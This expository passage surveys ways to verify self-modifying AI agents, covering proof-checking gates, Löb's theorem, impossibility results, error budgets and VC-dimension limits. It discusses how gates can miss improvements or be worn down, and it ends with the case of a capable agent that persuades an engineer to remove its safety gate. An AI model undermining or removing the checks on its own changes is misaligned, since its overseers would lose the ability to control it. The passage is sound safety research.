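A critic of MIRI's research, who had worked on program verification, doubted that the Löbian obstacle mattered for real software. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without a formal theory, and programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program. An agent can also choose rewrites that are easy to analyse. The heating program could divide the possible pipe temperatures into a few ranges and list which ranges might follow each one under the new code. A computer can then check that no sequence of these changes leads to frozen pipes.

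A defender of the research replied that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability, and that the research starts by requiring a proof for each change. The difficulty comes from long chains of successors. Nobody can check the routines of version 1,000,000 in advance, so the designers would have to argue that it is safe because version 999,999 builds only safe successors, and so on back to version 1. Version 1 needs the same argument, which relies on the soundness of later proofs.

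They also disagreed about human reasoning. The defender accepted that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but doubted that it is reliable enough for billions of changes in a row. Keeping the total risk below 10 percent over a billion changes requires an average risk per change below about one in ten billion. The critic expected that some way of reasoning closer to human judgement than to formal logic could be safe enough, but neither could point to a system that settled the question.

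Another participant imagined a robot arm that bakes cakes next to a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a real chance of pressing the button. The designers then let the robot rewrite all its code, including the module, as long as the module approves. The module should presumably approve a faster sorting routine that gives the same results. It's less clear how it should judge a proposal for a better safety module, because it would have to consider every plan that the new module might let through.

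### What a fixed gate has to ask

The obstacle remains even with a fixed gate if the gate requires proof of too strong a claim. Suppose it requires a proof in T that version 2 of the heating program will keep the pipes from freezing forever, including after later rewrites. Version 2 will install whatever the gate accepts, so the proof must show that everything the gate will ever accept is safe. For a safety goal like this one, proving this again requires the consistency of T, which T cannot prove.

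The gate can ask a narrower question instead. It can require a proof that, if the pipes are above 5°C when version 2 takes over:

- the pipes don't freeze while version 2 is in control;
- version 2 changes its code, or builds other agents, only through the gate;
- the pipes are above 5°C whenever version 2 hands over control.

None of these conditions is about later proofs. If T is sound and version 1 meets them, every later version meets them too, so the pipes never freeze. The designers reach that conclusion by reasoning outside T, where they can assume that T is sound. The agent can't derive it in T, but the gate doesn't require it to.

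An agent that weighs the long-term effects of its choices, as the Gödel machine does, still has to estimate what will happen after it hands over control, and the gate doesn't help with that. The gate also works only if the designers can state what they want as conditions on one version at a time.

To trust the gate themselves, the designers need to know that its code accepts only valid proofs and that what its logic proves is true. The first is an ordinary claim about a small program. Verifying the second for a theorem prover takes stronger axioms than the prover's own, such as the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, which Fallenstein and Kumar assumed. With a fixed gate, people have to accept stronger axioms only once. If the agent may replace the gate with an equally strong one, they have to ask again at each replacement whether what the new gate's logic proves is true. Milawa avoids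 this by accepting a new checker only if it proves nothing the old one couldn't.

### Changes that carry their own proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for programming languages. Reflection is a program's ability to inspect and modify itself. Many computer scientists gave up on its most powerful forms because a program that can change the meaning of its own instructions is very hard to reason about. Amin's design has three parts. The *substrate* is the system that changes, the *gate* is a small trusted checker, and the *proposer* suggests changes and supplies the evidence that the gate requires. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model, and nobody has to trust it because the gate checks the evidence.

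In Amin's main example, the substrate is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. One of its rules determines what happens when a program applies one thing to others, as when (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2 and gives 3. A proposer can change this rule so that applying a number means multiplying by it, and (2 3 4) then gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The gate requires a proof that the new rule is a *conservative extension* of the old one, which roughly means that everything that already worked still gives the same result, including (+ 1 2). The proof checker Lean verifies the proof, and the gate admits the change.

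The gate rejects a proposal to double every numerical result. Under that rule, (+ 1 2) would give 6 instead of 3, so no proof of conservative extension exists, and the change never reaches the running program.

If each change preserves all earlier results, any series of changes does too, so the gate can check each change without considering later ones. The requirement does little to ensure that a change is useful, since a rule that made (2 3 4) equal to 7 would presumably pass as well.

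Amin also lets the gate change. A second interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on, forming a tower. The standard that a gate applies is stored one level up, where a program can modify it, but only through the gate at that higher level. Lean's checker stays fixed throughout. Before approving a new standard, a higher gate may have to verify that everything the standard admits will be acceptable. If the new standard relies on proofs in the same logic, this looks like A1's problem with A0. Amin's open questions include the proof theory of repeated reflection and which substrates and gates can't work together at all.

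### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

A gate that requires proof will reject some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can always reach a verdict while accepting every improvement and nothing else.

They give a program a score of 1 if, on input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise its score is 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and suppose that some gate always reaches a verdict. Now let q be the following program:

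1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

Step 1 requires q to use its own code, and Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is wrong in both cases.

The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some program scores higher than another. Random choices don't help the gate. If a randomised gate always stops and gives the right verdict at least two thirds of the time, we can calculate its verdict for every possible series of coin flips and take the majority. That would give a non-random gate that is never wrong, which the argument rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret may prevent a proposer from writing q,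 but q still exists.

Moser and colleagues also consider an easier task, in which the gate only has to find one improvement in a list that contains one, and may read the code of the program that generates the list. Suppose the list is q followed by endless copies of p, and q outputs 0 if the gate picks q and 1 otherwise. If the gate picks q, it has picked a program no better than p. If it picks p or nothing, it has missed an improvement.

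Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about single proposals is close to Rice's theorem. It rules out only a gate that accepts no bad changes and rejects no good ones. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change, and neither does one that demands proofs from a sound theory. However, p may have a score of 0 because it runs forever, and no computer can list all the programs that run forever. A computer could list every change the proof-demanding gate would accept by going through all proofs, so that gate must miss infinitely many improvements. The result therefore limits how much an agent behind such a gate can improve, but does not make the agent less safe.

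### Tests with a time limit

The impossibility result no longer applies if the gate has to judge only what programs do within a fixed number of steps. If there are finitely many proposals, the gate can run each one up to the limit and accept one that scores higher than the present program. The program q is no longer a counterexample, because running the gate takes longer than the limit, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

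But the designers care about the true score, which ignores the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show that a series of accepted changes can lower it at every step. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but takes slightly too long on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update makes it fast enough on one task but wrong on another, which raises the measured score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5.

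The loss occurred even though the gate applied its standard correctly and nobody tried to deceive it. The designers could discover the loss by occasionally testing with a longer time limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the loss can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### An error budget

Some self-improving systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley Gödel Machine, rewrite their own code and use test results instead of proofs to guide the search for better versions. But a bad change can pass a test on a limited sample by luck. If each change has an independent 0.1 percent chance of introducing an error, the chance that 1,000 changes introduce none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 36.8 percent.

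The gate can avoid this by becoming stricter over time. Suppose it allows the nth change an error chance of 0.1%/n², which is 0.1 percent for the first change, 0.025 percent for the second and about 0.011 percent for the third. The chance of no error is then

(1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.001/4) × (1 − 0.001/9) × …,

which stays at about 99.8 percent over any number of changes. This works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to only about 1.645. The total chance of an error is therefore at most 0.1645 percent, even if the errors aren't independent. An *error budget* is a fixed total like this one, which the gate divides among all its decisions.

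*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a budget in a gate that compares each candidate with the present version on fresh examples. The gate accepts the candidate only if the result would be very unlikely if the candidate were no better. With a budget of 5 percent, the gate can allow an error chance of 5%/(1 × 2) = 2.5 percent for the first test, 5%/(2 × 3) = 0.83 percent for the second, and so on. These never add up to more than 5 percent. Failed tests also use up part of the budget, since otherwise a proposer could keep trying until a candidate passed by chance. Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays within the budget, provided each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

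Stricter tests need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. By a formula in the paper, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for the first test to detect an improvement of one percentage point with 90 percent probability, and about 631,000 are enough for the thousandth.

Wu and colleagues tried the gate on a program that classifies images. Each test compared two versions of the program on 25,000 randomly drawn images. In the first test, the new version alone was right on 3,941 draws and the old version alone on 954, so the gate accepted the change. In the second, the counts were 401 and 405, and the gate refused the new version, which had looked slightly better during development. On separate images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. These tests show that the procedure can run, but two decisions are weak evidence for a guarantee over a long series of decisions.

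The simulations are more informative, but they support the budget only modestly. In one set of 2,000 series with 40 proposals each, a gate that relied on just eight comparisons per proposal accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5 percent of the series. Neither the gate with the budget nor one that applied an ordinary 5 percent test to each change accepted any, and the ordinary test needed fewer comparisons. In other simulations, the budget lowered the share of series with an error from 3–4 percent to at most 0.2 percent. Nearly all the errors it prevented came from accepting changes that had no effect, and the systems ended up performing worse because the gate also rejected more of the useful changes.

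The guarantee concerns an average score over a fixed range of situations. A new heating routine could have a better average and still let the pipes freeze on one night in a million. The test also compares the two versions as they are now and doesn't measure how each would later modify itself. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the gate, its test data and its record of the budget in a protected layer that the agent's changes can't alter.

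### When safe and unsafe changes look alike

A gate with an error budget has to keep getting stricter, which may eventually stop the agent from improving. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks when a gate can meet two conditions at once. The gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum over all steps. Its chances of accepting a safe change must sum to infinity, so that the agent never stops improving.

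Suppose the gate gives each proposal a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, with the average for safe changes one standard deviation higher. If the gate sets its threshold so that only one in a thousand unsafe changes passes, it accepts about 1.8 percent of the safe ones. If only one in a million unsafe changes may pass, it accepts about 0.009 percent. With a total risk budget of 1 spread over a million proposals, it would accept at most about 87, even if all of them were safe.

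Scrivens proves that the two conditions conflict if safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the gate can see and the allowed error falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, as the schedule 0.1%/n² does. A schedule that falls more slowly, such as one proportional to 1/(n (ln n)²), might satisfy both conditions. The conflict can also disappear if the designers restrict proposals so that safe and unsafe ones no longer overlap.

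The theorem assumes a fixed limit on how well the gate can tell the two kinds apart. A gate like the one by Wu and colleagues can collect more evidence for each later test. Four times as many independent comparisons double the distance between the bell curves, measured in standard deviations. This lets the gate become stricter without refusing almost every good change, but the tests need more and more comparisons. Wu and colleagues reach a compatible result. If the budget is finite and the strength of the evidence in each test has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite.

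Scrivens proposes to avoid the conflict through verification. Suppose the designers have verified that the heating program's current settings keep the pipes at least 4°C above freezing in every weather pattern on a list. They also know that moving the settings by one unit changes the temperature by at most 2°C. All settings less than 2 units away are then safe for that list, so the gate can accept them with no chance of error.

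This argument is a proof, so the approach again relies on a fixed checker. It works because the gate checks the settings themselves, and no settings near the verified ones are unsafe, so safe and unsafe settings cannot overlap there. The agent can make endless changes this way, but it stays within 2 units of its starting point unless someone verifies a new one. This satisfies Scrivens's condition of endless acceptances, although the total improvement may be small.

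All 50 changes to the language model GPT-2 that Scrivens tested within the permitted distance were safe, meaning that a measure of the model's errors in predicting text stayed below twice its original value. The permitted distance depended on an estimate of the model's sensitivity to changes, based on samples and a safety factor of five. The check's error rate is therefore zero only if that estimate was high enough.

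### Limiting how flexible the agent can become

An agent can also make its test results meaningless by becoming too flexible. Suppose the heating program predicts frost from a single humidity reading and can upgrade itself to use more complicated curves. A polynomial of degree 9 can separate frosty nights from mild ones for any ten different readings, whichever nights had frost. A perfect fit to ten nights therefore gives no reason to expect a correct prediction for the eleventh.

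The *VC dimension* of a family of predictors measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible set of yes-or-no answers. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider the set of all predictors that an agent could reach through changes it would accept. They show that some amount of data is always enough to bring the agent close to the best predictor in this set, whatever process generates the data, if and only if the set has a finite VC dimension. An agent that raises the degree of its polynomials whenever this improves the fit has no such guarantee, though it may still learn well from particular kinds of data.

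Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a change only if it reduces the error on separate validation data by more than a set margin and the new predictor belongs to a family of limited VC dimension that the designers fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount. The gate needs no error budget, because the statistical bound covers every predictor in the family at once. But it can accept only a limited number of changes. If the error starts at 20 percent, the best predictor in the family has an error of 5 percent, and each change must lower the error by at least one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 15 changes.

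An agent that values greater flexibility may want to weaken the limit. Wang and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on *gate integrity*, which means that the gate stays fixed, something outside the agent enforces it, or every change to it preserves the same limit. They point out that whatever protects the gate needs protection too, and they don't claim to have solved this regress. Separate hardware might protect the gate from a heating program, but a more capable agent that wanted to get rid of the gate could try to persuade an engineer to replace it.
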